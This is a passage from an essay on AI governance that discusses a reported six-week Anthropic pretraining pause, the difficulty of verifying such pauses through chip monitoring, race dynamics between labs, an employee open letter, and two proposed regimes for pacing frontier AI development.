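If a lab loses little by delaying a run, people may doubt that the delay changed anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post about the essay, one reader asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Others reply that an employee would expose a false claim this public, and that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. Another points out that Anthropic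 moved researchers to safety work, which is harder to explain as a normal gap between runs. The same commenter notes that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, so Anthropic may have given up less of its lead than Amodei implied.

Counting chips could not settle the question, because the same chips stay in the same buildings and draw similar amounts of power whether they pre-train a new model, improve an old one or answer customers. A sensor that distinguishes training from other work would do better, but it could not easily tell pre-training from the post-training that the skeptical reader had in mind. People inside the company could tell the two apart, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that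 of its employees.

Anthropic's behavior fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader sometimes waits while the follower always races, but it is too early to tell whether the followers are racing harder. If SpaceXAI, Google or a Chinese lab overtakes Anthropic by the spring, the company will face the choice the model describes, and how long it then keeps to its higher standard will be more informative than the first six weeks were. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's example will move other labs in the right direction, because the company has to stay near the front to influence them and so draws them into racing too.

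### Asking for restraint together

Many people inside the labs seem to want restraint that binds everyone. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, and the rival labs' leaders who backed it did so the day it appeared. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all of these labs and would presumably lose sales if they slowed down.

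This is close to the situation in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm would stop if its rivals did but keeps going because it cannot see whether they have. The signatures are weaker evidence than the delay, because signing a letter is easy and the signers are not a random sample of their companies' staff. But they asked for tools and not just promises, as *Racing to Ruin* recommends. By early December the labs' shared support had not led to any joint slowdown.

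Such tools would have to measure different things depending on the kind of pacing. CyberScoop describes two routes that Amodei considered: limiting the computing power that labs may use for AI research, or giving someone the authority to block the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards labs for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the first. He thinks the second would unavoidably involve contested judgments about which models are too dangerous, because no one can yet measure the risk well.

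The two routes also differ in how much an overseer can learn from chips. To block an unsafe model, a government needs to examine the model and its safeguards, and the number of chips used to train it can at most justify that examination. A limit on research compute is itself a limit on chips, and it would cover the experiments that Anthropic's delay left running. But an overseer would have to tell research from serving customers inside data centers that do both, and labs can move chips from one to the other in a day. Concentration would help with this task more than with most, because few labs are close enough to the frontier to need such a limit, and an overseer could place staff in each of them.
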